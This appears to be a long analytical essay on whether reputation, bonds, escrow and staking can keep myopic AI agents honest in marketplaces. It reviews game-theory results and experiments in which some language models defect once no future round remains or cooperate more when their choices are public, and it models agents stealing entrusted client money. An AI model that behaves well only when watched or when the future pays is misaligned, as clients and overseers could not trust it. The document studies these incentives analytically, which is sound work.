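Most markets don't consist of two players who meet for a thousand rounds. A supplier stays while its customers come and go. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, a survey of the field, use a game of this kind. A firm chooses high or low effort, and each period a new customer chooses between a customised product, which is good only if the firm makes an effort, and a standard one. The firm's payoff comes first in each pair:

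| | Customised product | Standard product |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low effort earns the firm one point more than high effort, whatever the customer does. A firm that never looks ahead therefore always chooses low effort. Customers expect this and buy the standard product, so each side gets 1, when the firm could have had 2 and customers 3. A patient firm can do better if customers respond to any lapse by buying only the standard product from then on. By keeping its effort high, the firm gives up 1 point now to keep an extra 1 in every later period, which is worthwhile if its discount factor δ is at least one half.

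Here the customers may be entirely myopic. Each shops once and picks whatever is best for her that day, given what she expects the firm to do. In *Reputation*, another set of MIT slides, Manea treats a series of one-time customers and a single very impatient customer as the same thing.

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) proves the classic theorem for this setting. The theorem concerns the action the firm would most like to commit to publicly, which in the example is high effort. If customers assign any positive probability, however small, to the firm being a type that always takes this action, then in every equilibrium the firm earns at least an amount that approaches its payoff under that commitment as δ approaches 1. The folk theorem allows almost any outcome, but this result rules out the bad ones for a patient firm.

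Wolitzky's proof is easy to follow with numbers. Suppose customers start with a 1% belief that the firm is the committed type, and the firm chooses high effort every time. A customer buys the standard product only if she thinks the chance of high effort is at most 50%. Each time this happens, the firm's high effort at least doubles the next customer's belief that it is the committed type. A belief that starts at 1% can double at most six times, because a seventh doubling would take it past 100%. So at most six customers buy the standard product, and all the others buy the customised one. In the worst case those six come first and the firm earns nothing from them, so its average payoff is at least 2δ⁶.

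The firm's guaranteed payoff is 1.88 at δ = 0.99 and 1.06 at δ = 0.9. Below about δ = 0.89 it is less than 1, which the firm could get by never making an effort, so the guarantee has no value. At δ = 0, where the firm is fully myopic, the guaranteed payoff is zero. The firm has to make an effort for six customers who don't reward it before it wins customers who do, and a myopic firm wouldn't make that effort even for the first customer.

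*Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) adds exit to a game of this sort and finds a requirement much like the honesty condition. In the setting it covers, reputation guarantees the supplier its commitment payoff only if the supplier is patient enough to act well when doing so earns the largest possible reward. Customers must also believe that the supplier will act on its incentives, and they have no reason to believe this if they suspect that it is myopic.

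Wolitzky explains why reputation can work less well with a far-sighted customer than with a one-time customer, even though the far-sighted customer could reward and punish the firm over many years. A customer who deals with the same firm for years may fear that it will change its conduct as soon as she starts to trust it. Because she has never trusted it, its past good behaviour cannot prove her wrong. A customer who shops only once has no later treatment to fear. Wolitzky also reports a theorem by Cripps and Thomas showing that two equally patient players who want the same thing can both end up with almost nothing.

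Myopia is therefore harmless or even useful in an agent that buys, but ruinous in one that sells. If a developer deployed the same myopic agent in both roles, it would shop sensibly but couldn't be trusted with customers' money. These models, however, assume that later customers see a seller's record automatically. In practice someone has to write the review, and a myopic buying agent has no reason to do so unless its owner makes reporting part of the job.

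### Higher fees, better records and longer bans

A marketplace operator who finds agents stealing can try to strengthen reputational incentives by paying agents more, catching more thefts, or shutting thieves out for longer. Suppose clients initially notice 80% of thefts, and a caught agent gets no work for the next 20 jobs. The table shows the future fees an agent expects to lose by taking the 400 when each change is made separately.

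| Arrangement | One-shot gain | Expected loss, δ = 0.9 | Expected loss, δ = 0.5 | Expected loss, δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, fee 50 | 350 | 316 | 40 | 0 |
| Fee raised to 100 | 300 | 632 | 80 | 0 |
| Every theft noticed | 350 | 395 | 50 | 0 |
| Permanent ban | 350 | 360 | 40 | 0 |

At δ = 0.9, the agent steals under the starting conditions, but any one of the three repairs is enough to stop it. At δ = 0.5, even all three together fail, because they give an expected loss of only 100 against a gain of 300. Extending the ban from 20 jobs to forever adds almost nothing to that loss, because the agent puts a weight of less than one in a million on the twentieth job.

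In the last column, the repairs add no reputational incentive because the agent gives the future zero weight. The higher fee does lower a fully myopic agent's one-shot gain from 350 to 300, but to remove the gain this way, the client would have to pay a fee of 400 to get 400 of bills paid.

More frequent work is a less obvious repair, and it helps agents that discount by calendar time. An agent that halves the value of a fee for each week of delay has a stake of 50 if it does one job a week. If it does one job a day, its discount factor per job rises to about 0.906 and its stake to about 480, which is more than the one-shot gain. But MONA and other kinds of myopic training discount by step or episode, so an agent trained that way gives no weight to the next job, however soon it comes.

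The reputation systems that Tomašev and colleagues propose for agents, such as records that nobody can alter, raise p. This is useful when agents value the future. If an agent doesn't, a perfect record still lets clients avoid it after it has robbed somebody, but doesn't give it a reason to refrain from robbing them.

### Patient agents that cheat anyway

Making agents far-sighted is not enough for reputation to keep them honest, because honesty also depends on p, the chance that clients notice a theft, and a good record can lower p. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents with high reputations should work with minimal intervention, while new ones face caps and mandatory oversight. An agent with δ = 0.9 is honest if clients are certain to notice, since it would lose 450 for a gain of 350. If its reputation leads clients to check less and halves the chance that they notice, its expected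 loss falls to 225, and it starts to steal.

A patient supplier can also exploit noise. Wolitzky describes a theorem of Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) about customers who can't observe effort and see only results that vary with luck. After a long run of good results, customers attribute a bad one to chance, so the supplier can occasionally slack off with little loss, and it does so infinitely often. Customers eventually work out what kind of supplier they have. Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee still holds because a discounted average depends mostly on the early periods, but it gives little protection to customers who arrive late enough.

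Longer records don't necessarily make sellers more honest. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2024) models a patient seller whose buyers each see how many times it cheated in its last K sales, but not in which order. If K is below a certain cutoff, the seller is honest in almost every period of every equilibrium. If K is above it, there are also equilibria in which the seller cheats exactly once in every K sales.

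A longer record weakens each buyer's incentive to punish cheating. A buyer who sees one instance of cheating in the last K sales knows that the seller isn't the honest type. She also knows that it cheats only once every K sales, so the chance that it will cheat her is about 1/K. If K is 10 and she accepts a risk of up to 25%, she buys as usual. Since buyers don't punish a single lapse, the seller does best to keep cheating at that rate. Pei's model concerns rational sellers of customised goods on platforms such as eBay, and some of its assumptions are special, for instance that buyers can't tell how long the seller has been trading. But it shows that more information about the past can make a patient seller behave worse.

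Reputation is less effective in Pei's model with erasable records. A firm can remove a bad sale from its record for less than it would cost to supply a good product, perhaps by paying the customer to delete a review. Buyers see how many good sales remain on the record but not how many sales the firm has erased. Some firms are honest and never erase anything. The others can pass for honest only by building a long record, and buyers expect honest firms to have longer records when firms tend to survive longer.

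In the simple honesty condition, it makes no difference whether a high δ comes from patience or from a high chance of survival, but here it does. As firms' expected lifespan grows, dishonest firms' payoffs fall almost to the minimum, even if nearly all firms are honest, and the share of periods in which they supply good products falls towards zero. An agent that can easily scrub its record may therefore do less honest work if it expects to live longer, even though it has more future to protect.

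## How current AI agents behave when no future is at stake

When players know that a game is in its last round, none of them can gain anything later by behaving well now, so a far-sighted player faces the same choice as a myopic one. An experimenter can therefore find out how an AI model behaves without a reputational stake by telling it that this round is the last. The experiment is easy to run because the model doesn't have to be myopic, but this also limits what the results show about myopic models.

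### The last of ten rounds

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 language models from seven developers on 38 standard games, in 51,906 trials. Ten of the games set cooperation against self-interest, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three games in which players contribute to a common pot. Affonso told the models that they would play ten rounds, showed them the full history before each move and labelled the options with neutral letters. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 5 while the other player gets nothing.

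Against an opponent that plays Tit-for-Tat, a model that always cooperates earns 30 points over the ten rounds. One that defects only in the last round earns 32, which is 2 points more than always cooperating and 18 more than the 14 points it would earn by always defecting.

The table shows how often some of the models cooperated, as a percentage of their games, pooled over all ten cooperation games and all opponents.

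| Model (developer) | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of its 61 games in the ninth round and in none of them in the tenth. An agent that cooperates only to protect its reputation would behave this way, and Affonso compares the pattern to that of the self-interested player described by Kreps and colleagues, who imitates Tit-for-Tat until close to the end. Someone who had watched only the first nine rounds would have had no warning of the final change. GPT-4.1 behaved similarly.

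Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 40 of 72 games in the ninth round and 41 of 72 in the tenth and last, so the approaching end seems to have made no difference. Human players typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that cooperation is a "terminal value" for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, meaning they pursue it for its own sake. If so, their cooperation didn't depend on reputation, and they would still cooperate with no future at stake.

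Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds, and its defections in the other 43% may have been ordinary reciprocity, with almost no unprovoked betrayal. The most capable models played only against scripted opponents, some of which defect every time or choose at random. Over all rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected. At those rates, it would cooperate 57% of the time in any round where about six in ten opponents had just cooperated. However, these rates are pooled over all rounds, so they can't confirm that it played this way in the last one.

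GPT-5 Nano cooperated at most 2.7% of the time in any round. An agent that ignores later rounds would play this way, but so would one that values them fully and concludes, by backward induction from the tenth round, that cooperation is pointless from the start. The two can't be distinguished in a game with a known end. In either case, GPT-5 Nano showed almost no cooperation for myopia to reduce.

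Affonso is unsure whether Claude models cooperate because they treat cooperation as a terminal value. Their written reasons in the last round still mentioned fairness and mutual benefit, which fits that interpretation, but the models may simply not be inclined to apply backward induction when they decide whether to cooperate. A model that cooperates even though it understands that nobody can punish it has a disposition to cooperate, but one that hasn't thought about this might defect as soon as somebody points it out.

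Evidence from smaller models strengthens this doubt. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes play a game in which four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so a contributor loses 0.6 on each token while the group as a whole gains. Teo told the models either that the game had a fixed number of rounds or that it would continue after each round with a stated probability.

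The largest instruction-tuned model gave 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens per round when the game was open-ended, which is the direction the folk theorem would suggest. But when Teo announced the final round, that model contributed its usual amount at every setting except one, which Teo treats as noise. The smaller models didn't respond to the horizon. Teo concludes that the models recall a response that suits the general type of game rather than reason from their place in it. If so, a model may keep cooperating in the last round because it doesn't take into account that no rounds follow.

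This explains Qwen 2.5 better than it explains Claude Opus, a much more capable model. Affonso found that models from all the developers scored fairly similarly on games of strategic reasoning, so Opus is unlikely to keep cooperating because it can't reason strategically. It may still be disinclined to do so. A better test would tell Opus in the last round that its opponent can no longer retaliate, then check whether Opus still cooperates if that opponent has cooperated throughout.

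### Games that could end at any time

An open-ended game removes one of the two explanations of constant defection, because players cannot reason backward from a known last round. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments with the payoffs above, in which each match had a fixed probability of ending after each round. They told the models that probability and asked them to maximise their total score. The three tournaments compared below each began with 24 players, two copies each of ten classic strategies and of two language models.

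If the match ends with a probability of 25%, the next round arrives with a probability of 75%, and a player that counts later points in full has an effective discount factor of 0.75. Suppose that an opponent would answer one defection by defecting forever. Cooperation then earns 3 in every round, while defection earns 5 once and 1 afterwards, so cooperation pays when

3/(1−δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1−δ),

which requires δ to be at least one half. Two of the tournaments were above that threshold and one was far below it.

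| Chance that the match ends after a round | Effective δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much as the calculation recommends, and it seems to have reasoned along the same lines. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models classify a 10% sample of the reasons players gave for their moves. Google's models referred to the game's length, openly or in passing, in about 94% of their sampled reasons. When the chance of ending was 25%, they cooperated in 62.5% of the sampled moves where they mentioned the game's length and in 81.6% of those where they didn't.

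GPT-4o mini didn't adjust to the shorter horizon, although it also mentioned the horizon fairly often in its reasons. In one case it noted the 75% chance that the game would end but cooperated anyway because this might build trust if the game went on. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe it as becoming more cooperative as the future shrank, but match length explains the rise in its cooperation rate from 87% to 96%. Three-quarters of the matches in the last tournament ended after a single round, so the rate there mostly reflects opening moves. In the longer matches of the other tournaments, GPT-4o mini had more occasions to retaliate, which lowered its rate.

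GPT-4o mini did badly by cooperating steadily. After each phase, Payne and Alloui-Cros gave successful strategies more of the 24 places and unsuccessful ones fewer, using a rule that deliberately exaggerated differences in score. When matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, GPT-4o mini was eliminated by the third of five phases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash finished with 16 places. A marketplace that kept whichever agents earned the most from brief encounters might likewise lose the ones that cooperate by disposition. However, Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so chance may have affected which strategies survived.

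### Reasoning about one round

Some models ignore later rounds even when they have good reason to consider them. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared three small models, built to reason at length before answering, with two ordinary instruction-following ones. Each model played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted opponents. Some opponents were generous and sustained mutual cooperation, while others were extortionate and exploited a cooperating partner.

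Jung and colleagues found that the reasoning models often calculated only the payoff from a single round. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 5p + (1−p) = 4p + 1, which is larger for every value of p, so the model defects. The algebra is correct for one round, but it treats p as fixed, even though defecting now makes many opponents less likely to cooperate in the next round.

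This is close to what Xu and Hubinger call myopic cognition, and it appeared in models that were supposed to be playing a long game. Jung and colleagues added one sentence reminding Qwen3-8B, one of the reasoning models, that the best move for the current round may not give the highest total over the whole game. Qwen3-8B cooperated more with generous opponents than with extortionate ones, by 53 percentage points without the reminder and 80 with it. The same sentence had no useful effect on the instruction-following model.

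Qwen3-8B was therefore short-sighted because of how it set up the problem, not because of its preferences. This is good for a client, since an owner could put a reminder to consider the future in the agent's standing instructions. It is worse for a developer who relies on myopia for safety, because a single sentence in the input can lead such a model to take the future into account.

The same models were not consistent short-term maximisers either. In separate one-round games, the reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time when they knew nothing of the opponent's reputation, although by their own algebra they should never have cooperated. They also cooperated 53 points more often with strangers who had good reputations than with those who had bad ones, even though the opponent's record doesn't change which move pays more in a single round. So the reasoning models were also following something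 like a norm of treating decent players well, whatever they calculated in the long games.

### When other agents can hear about it

Jung and colleagues used those one-round games to test whether models behave differently when their choices go on a public record. They told the model in half of the trials that future opponents would see its choice, and in the other half that its choice was anonymous. The reasoning models cooperated 11.6 points more often when the choice was public, and the instruction-following models 3.9 points more often. No future opponent ever appeared, so the models must have been responding to the prospect of one or acting on a habit of behaving better when somebody is watching. A fully myopic agent would not respond to the prospect, though it could have the habit.

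In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding experiment, in which an agent's record affects how others treat it later. Agents take turns as donor and recipient, and a donor can give up c so that the recipient gains a larger benefit b. No two agents meet twice, so a recipient can never repay its donor or punish a refusal. If agents help only those who have always helped others, a donor that gives up c now can expect b in the next round, when it is the recipient. Giving is therefore worthwhile when the discount factor δ is at least c/b. If c is 1 and b is 5, a δ of 0.2 is enough.

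This arrangement works only if the other agents learn who refused. In one version of the game they didn't, while in the other each recipient posted a public message that could praise or criticise its donor. Zhu and colleagues call this gossip. They ran the game with eight language models, four of which they class as reasoning models.

Without gossip, all four reasoning models always refused to donate, which is the only stable outcome in theory. With gossip, they donated 69%, 73%, 98% and 100% of the time. When they knew how many rounds the game would last, they mostly refused even with gossip, as theory also predicts. The chat models followed the theory less closely. GPT-4o mini donated 36% of the time without gossip, and some chat models kept donating in games with a known end. The samples are small, since each agent had only four chances to donate per game and Zhu and colleagues ran each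 version five times, but the difference between the reasoning models' donation rates with and without gossip is too large to be noise.

Those open-ended games used a discount factor of 0.99, so the future counted almost in full. Zhu and colleagues then varied the discount factor while still letting the agents gossip. Cooperation generally fell as the discount factor fell, and it collapsed under heavy discounting. The decline was clearest among the reasoning models, and the discount factor appeared in their explanations of their choices. Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to putting a myopic agent into a reputation system.

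Zhu and colleagues also added a scripted agent that always refused to give and never posted a message. The other agents gave to it less and less as it met more of them and criticism of it accumulated. A myopic agent with no disposition to be honest would presumably also receive less over time, but only after the agents that met it first had already given to it.

Models that calculate their incentives seem to lose the most cooperation when no future is at stake. Gemini 3 Pro and Zhu and colleagues' reasoning models cooperated when it benefited them and stopped when it didn't. GPT-4o mini ignored the horizon in the tournaments but responded to incentives in the donation game, where it gave 99% of the time with gossip and still gave 36% of the time without it, when giving couldn't benefit it. A client might want an agent that cooperates regardless of incentives to hold its 400, but not to negotiate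 on its behalf, since anyone willing to defect could exploit the agent. Claude Opus 4.6 is hard to classify because it withheld cooperation from defectors but didn't turn on its partners at the end.

### A short future and a myopic objective

All of these experiments either shortened the future a model faced or asked the model to discount it, and none trained a model to disregard the future. This difference matters more for some models than for others.

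Patience and the chance of survival enter the honesty condition only as a product, so a model that calculates should respond to a low discount factor (δ) as it does to a high chance that the game will end. When matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an effective discount factor of 0.25 and defected almost every time. It would presumably do the same in a game that never ended if its objective had a δ of 0.25, and with a δ of 0 it would have no reason to cooperate.

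This reasoning doesn't work for a model that cooperates by disposition, because its conduct never depended on future payoffs. Announcing the last round changes only the model's situation, whereas myopic training changes the model itself. Suppose a developer trained Claude Opus 4.6 on one job at a time, and some jobs let it keep the client's money without losing reward or approval. Training would then reward the theft and might weaken the disposition that kept Opus cooperating in the tenth round. The disposition might survive if the approval term penalized theft or if the chance never arose. We can't tell which would happen from Opus's record in the last round of a game, because that record comes from a model with a different training history.

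An experiment could settle the matter by training a model on one-step rewards and then placing it among agents that gossip. A fully myopic model should behave the same way whether its choices are public or private, and whether the game has two rounds left or two hundred. Its rate of cooperation would then measure its disposition, and comparing it with the same model before training would show how much of that disposition training had removed. The studies by Affonso, Payne and Alloui-Cros, Zhu, Jung and Teo did not include such a test.

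A model that behaves the same whether or not it expects future interactions is not necessarily dishonest, or even myopic. In the tournaments, GPT-4o mini cooperated 87.6% of the time when matches were likely to be long and 87.1% when they were shorter. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated, in the first round or the last. Both seem indifferent to how long a match will last, but a client would have very different experiences with them.

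These games also don't measure how much weight a model gives to the future when nobody tells it what to maximise. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash give only a weak bound. For cooperation to give the higher expected score in the tournament with a 25% chance of ending, the model's own discount factor per round, multiplied by 0.75, had to be at least one half, so the factor had to be at least two-thirds. This assumes that the model was calculating and that it expected permanent retaliation. Payne and Alloui-Cros had also told it to maximise its total score, which amounts to telling it to use a factor of 1, so the bound shows only that it roughly followed an instruction. Zhu and colleagues showed that models can work out how an agent with a given discount factor should act, and will act that way when asked, but this leaves open what they would do if given no discount factor. A round in a text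 game also takes no particular length of time, so even a well-measured preference over rounds might reveal little about how an agent would weigh a fee today against one next month.

The games are artificial in other ways. The models played for points, and the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 appear in many textbooks, so a model might recognise the prisoner's dilemma despite the neutral labels and play as it learned in training that a player should. An agent handling real money would have more distractions, and might have clearer instructions about whose money it was.

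Results also change from one version of a model to the next. In Affonso's cooperation games, OpenAI's small models went from cooperating 50.3% of the time (GPT-4o Mini) to 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano), while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 56.8% (Gemini 3). These trends don't reliably predict how a developer's other models will behave. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 35.7% of the time, down from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.4 was back up to 48.4%. In final rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 32.2% of the time and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, 58.9%. Affonso ran only one trial for each combination of game and opponent with the most capable models, so some of the variation is imprecision, but the largest shifts are too big for that to explain. The developers have since released newer models, and a client can't assume that an upgraded agent will treat its last job as the old one did.

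## Bonds, escrow and immediate payment

A client who can't predict how an agent will treat its last job can ask it to put up a bond. If the bond is worth B, a thief who gets caught loses B as well as its later fees, so honest dealing pays when

p × (B + δf/(1−δ)) ≥ G − f.

The second term in the bracket is the reputational stake, which shrinks to zero as δ approaches zero. Because the bond is not multiplied by δ, a large enough bond deters even an agent that ignores the future. The table gives the smallest bond that keeps the bill-paying agent from taking the client's 400, which would bring it a one-time gain of 350.

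| Agent's δ | Clients notice every theft | Clients notice half of thefts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | 700 |
| 0.8 | 150 | 500 |
| 0.9 | none needed | 250 |

Clients seldom know an agent's discount factor. To be safe, they can ask every agent for the bond in the first row, but patient agents then have to put up money that their reputations make unnecessary.

The idea of bonding people against malfeasance comes from a 1974 proposal by the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler to deter law enforcers from taking bribes. Each enforcer would pay an entrance fee as large as the temptation to take bribes, receive the interest on it as extra salary, and get the fee back as a pension after a clean career. The scheme assumes that the enforcer cares about retirement, which a myopic agent doesn't.

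### A bond that comes back too late

By the time an agent holds the client's 400, it has already posted its bond, B. If it gets the bond back T periods later for being honest, that repayment is worth only δ^T × B to it today. The next table shows the bond needed for 350 of deterrence if clients notice every theft and the agent can discard its identity, so it has no later fees to lose.

| The bond comes back | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0 |
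|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of the same period | 350 | 350 | 350 |
| One period later | 389 | 700 | no bond is enough |
| Five periods later | 593 | 11,200 | no bond is enough |
| Ten periods later | 1,004 | 358,400 | no bond is enough |

A fully myopic agent would also refuse to post such a bond if it had the choice. It gives no weight to a refund next month, so it compares a loss of 350 with a fee of 50. If its owner posts the money instead, the agent will take the job, but the owner bears any loss of the bond (see contracts and liability, below).

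To influence a myopic agent, a bond has to be settled within the agent's horizon, which may be very short for an agent trained on one step at a time. If the agent optimizes over an episode of ten jobs, a bond settled after the tenth job but before the episode ends can still affect its behavior. Losing the bond must also reduce whatever the agent is trying to maximize. An agent that wants a high score for the job won't be deterred by losing money unless the loss lowers its score.

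Settling sooner leaves more thefts undetected. Suppose that each day of checking uncovers half of the thefts not yet found, and that the agent discounts by a factor of δ per day. Three days of checking then uncover 87.5% of thefts. For an agent with δ = 0.9, three days is the best checking period, and a bond of about 549 is enough. With δ = 0.5, the best period is one day and the bond rises to 1,400. With δ = 0, no waiting period works, and the client needs a check that finishes before the job does.

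### Escrow

In escrow, the client puts up the money, so the agent needs no capital and risks only the fee it hopes to earn.

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for escrow using a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Client and agent agree on a price, and the client locks the money in the program. After the agent submits its work, an evaluator the client named when creating the job either approves it, which pays the agent, or rejects it, which refunds the client. Anybody can trigger a refund after a deadline. Once the agent has submitted its work, the client can't simply withdraw the money, which protects the agent from a client who takes the work and leaves.

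Escrow is a good way to stop a myopic agent from skimping. Suppose that doing a job properly costs the agent 20 of its fee of 50. If the client pays in advance, the agent does nothing and keeps 50. If the fee sits in escrow and an evaluator spots a fake with probability p, the agent earns (1−p) × 50 on average by faking the work and 30 by doing it, so it works if p is at least 40%. The fee must still arrive within the agent's horizon, so an evaluator who takes a week may leave the agent with no reason to work.

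Escrow for the fee does little to protect the client's 400, however, because an agent that steals the money gives up its fee anyway. This is why the one-shot gain is 350 and not 400. Crapis and colleagues give an example in which a client hires an agent to exchange one digital currency for another. The fee goes into escrow, but the money to be exchanged goes straight to the agent, which has to deposit the proceeds before it can submit the job. If it never submits, the deadline passes and the client gets back only the fee. With our numbers, the client recovers 50 and loses 400. The example is an illustration, and the core standard is meant to stay small. Optional add-ons could require the agent to post a bond, but the core functions do not.

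For bill-paying, it is better to put the 400 in escrow too and have the program pay the billers directly when an invoice matches. The agent never holds the money, so there is no theft to deter. This doesn't work for an agent that needs discretion over the money, such as one that trades on a client's behalf.

The x402 payment protocol is at the other extreme. Software pays for a service as part of the web request for it, so the seller is paid within even a very short horizon. But once the buyer has paid, x402 by itself gives it no recourse against a seller that delivers rubbish. This hardly matters for a database lookup costing a fraction of a cent.

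### Stakes in the model of Gatta and colleagues

Gatta and colleagues analyse a *stake*, a bond that grows with the money an agent handles. The quality of the agent's reviews (F) and the amount of evidence behind them (M), both between 0 and 1, determine how much money clients entrust to it (V). Each period the agent either cheats, which pushes it back to a poor position, or works honestly and chooses a quality level q. Good quality gradually raises F.

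Write θ for the share of V that the agent can take, φ for its fee rate, s for the stake as a share of V, R for the cost of starting again, and *a* for the cost of locking up one unit of stake for one period. Cheating then pays, in the current period,

(θ − s) × V − R,

and honest work pays

φV − asV − c(q),

where c(q) is the cost of quality. The model subtracts the stake in the same period as the theft and assumes that nobody gets away with it. That is why the stake can restrain a myopic agent here.

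Comparing the two payoffs, Gatta and colleagues derive a "myopic staking threshold",

s = (θ − φ − R/V*) / (1 − a),

where V* is the most that clients would entrust to an agent with a perfect record. Below the threshold, an agent with a good enough record gains today by cheating. In the running example θ is 1, φ is one eighth, and the other costs are zero, so the threshold is 87.5%, or 350 on a job of 400. If taking the money costs the agent 175, as in the earlier variant, the stake can fall to 175. If locking up money costs 5% per period, it rises to about 368.

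The threshold leaves out everything that happens later, so it is exact for a fully myopic agent, which does the same. A forward-looking agent may need a much smaller stake. In one numerical setting with a discount factor of 0.9, a stake of at most 30% is enough to remove every situation in which cheating pays. With the same parameters, the formula for a myopic agent gives about 61%.

Gatta and colleagues also show when a better record makes an agent more tempted to steal. If clients entrust 100 more to an agent that has no stake and whose record changes only slowly, it can steal θ × 100 more, while the value of staying honest rises by φ × 100/(1−δ). In the running example, these increases are 100 and 62.5 at δ = 0.8, so a better record makes theft more attractive. At δ = 0.9, the value of staying honest rises by 125, so a better record makes the agent safer. The switch comes at δ = 0.875.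 They prove the result only for slowly changing records, and in their simulations the pattern does not always hold as records change faster.

A fully myopic agent ignores the future business it would lose by cheating, so it will cheat unless its stake is large enough to deter it. A fixed bond will become too small as the agent's reviews improve and clients entrust it with larger sums. The stake therefore has to rise with the sum at risk, as it does in the model.

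Neither a fixed bond nor a proportional stake makes a myopic agent do good work. In the model, quality has a cost today and its only benefit is better reviews tomorrow. The agent picks the q that maximises

−c(q) + δ × (the value of its position next period).

With δ = 0, only the cost is left, so the agent chooses q = 0. The stake stops the agent from stealing but gives it no reason to make an effort, because the agent doesn't forfeit the stake for poor work.

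Among patient agents, a larger stake lowers quality because it makes each unit of future business less profitable, which weakens the incentive to build a good reputation. Gatta and colleagues advise setting the stake no higher than needed for deterrence.

Escrow could replace the lost reputational incentive by making the fee depend on quality, if an evaluator can measure quality immediately. The baseline numbers suggest a limit, though. Full quality costs 0.125 per period, but an agent with a perfect record earns only 0.06 in fees. Even if a client withheld the whole fee whenever quality fell below the required level, a myopic agent wouldn't supply quality above about 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1.

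### How much staking there is

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), the Ethereum standard behind the public registers of agents, includes a Validation Registry alongside its registers of identities and client feedback. Independent checkers use it to record whether an agent did its work properly. A checker might stake its own money and run the job again, or verify a cryptographic proof. The standard suggests stronger checks when more value is at risk, so a medical diagnosis would get a stronger check than a pizza order.

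In this design, the checker is the main party staking money. That should make the check more reliable, and so raise p, but it does not increase B for the agent doing the work. De Rossi and colleagues also leave rewards and slashing to whichever separate protocol carries out the checks.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every identity and feedback event on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found more than 170,000 registered agents but no confirmed working deployment of the Validation Registry on any of the three main networks. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) excludes that registry because it was not yet meaningfully populated.

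Most of the registered agents are also inactive. Depending on the blockchain, between 3% and 15% had a valid registration file and at least one working address where clients could reach them. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a survey of this field, cites a separate study that also found many registrations and little activity.

The feedback meant to work alongside the stakes is also weak. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of faking a reputation or ruining someone else's at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and under half a cent on the other two chains. They flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as apparently coordinated fake accounts. Without those reviewers' feedback, 87% of the rated agents on the Base chain would have no valid reviews.

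Some developers are working on stakes outside the registry. In the forum thread on *ERC-8004*, one describes a system called AgentChain in which the client puts its payment in escrow and the worker locks collateral. Anybody can then dispute the result during a challenge window. The two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step of the computation, which takes 11 rounds for 4 billion steps, and the loser forfeits its bond. These details come from the developer. The system applies to computations that someone can rerun, and the challenge window delays settlement, so a myopic worker ignores the consequences that follow it. In the thread on *ERC-8183*, the developer of an evaluator on a test network wrote that the evaluator required no staking while the team prepared for an audit.

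In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) raises the more basic difficulty that agents start with no assets to pledge. Xu proposes that they pledge their reputation instead, so that a default damages their record. This would not deter a myopic agent, because a damaged record affects only its later business.

A myopic agent might have a reason to stay honest if it could sell its reputation. Xiong and colleagues note that an ERC-8004 identity is a transferable token, so in principle an agent could finish a job honestly and sell its name at once. A buyer with δ = 0.9 would pay up to 450 for the later fees, which is more than the 350 that theft would bring. The sale would turn future business into immediate money, which even a myopic agent cares about. But a thief might pay more for a trusted name than an honest buyer would, and clients who knew that names were being sold would stop trusting them.

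### Paying for good conduct at once

Instead of taking something from an agent that cheats, an owner can give something to an agent that doesn't. If the agent gets a reward W at the end of every job in which nobody catches it cheating, an honest agent receives f + W. A thief receives G, plus W if it gets away with the theft. Honesty then pays when

p × W ≥ G − f,

which is the condition for a bond with W in place of B.

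An honest agent gets its bond back, so the bond costs little beyond the locked capital, whereas a reward costs the owner the full amount on every honest job. Nobody would pay an agent 350 on top of its fee for handling 400 of bills, so a reward makes sense only if the agent wants something that costs the owner little to provide.

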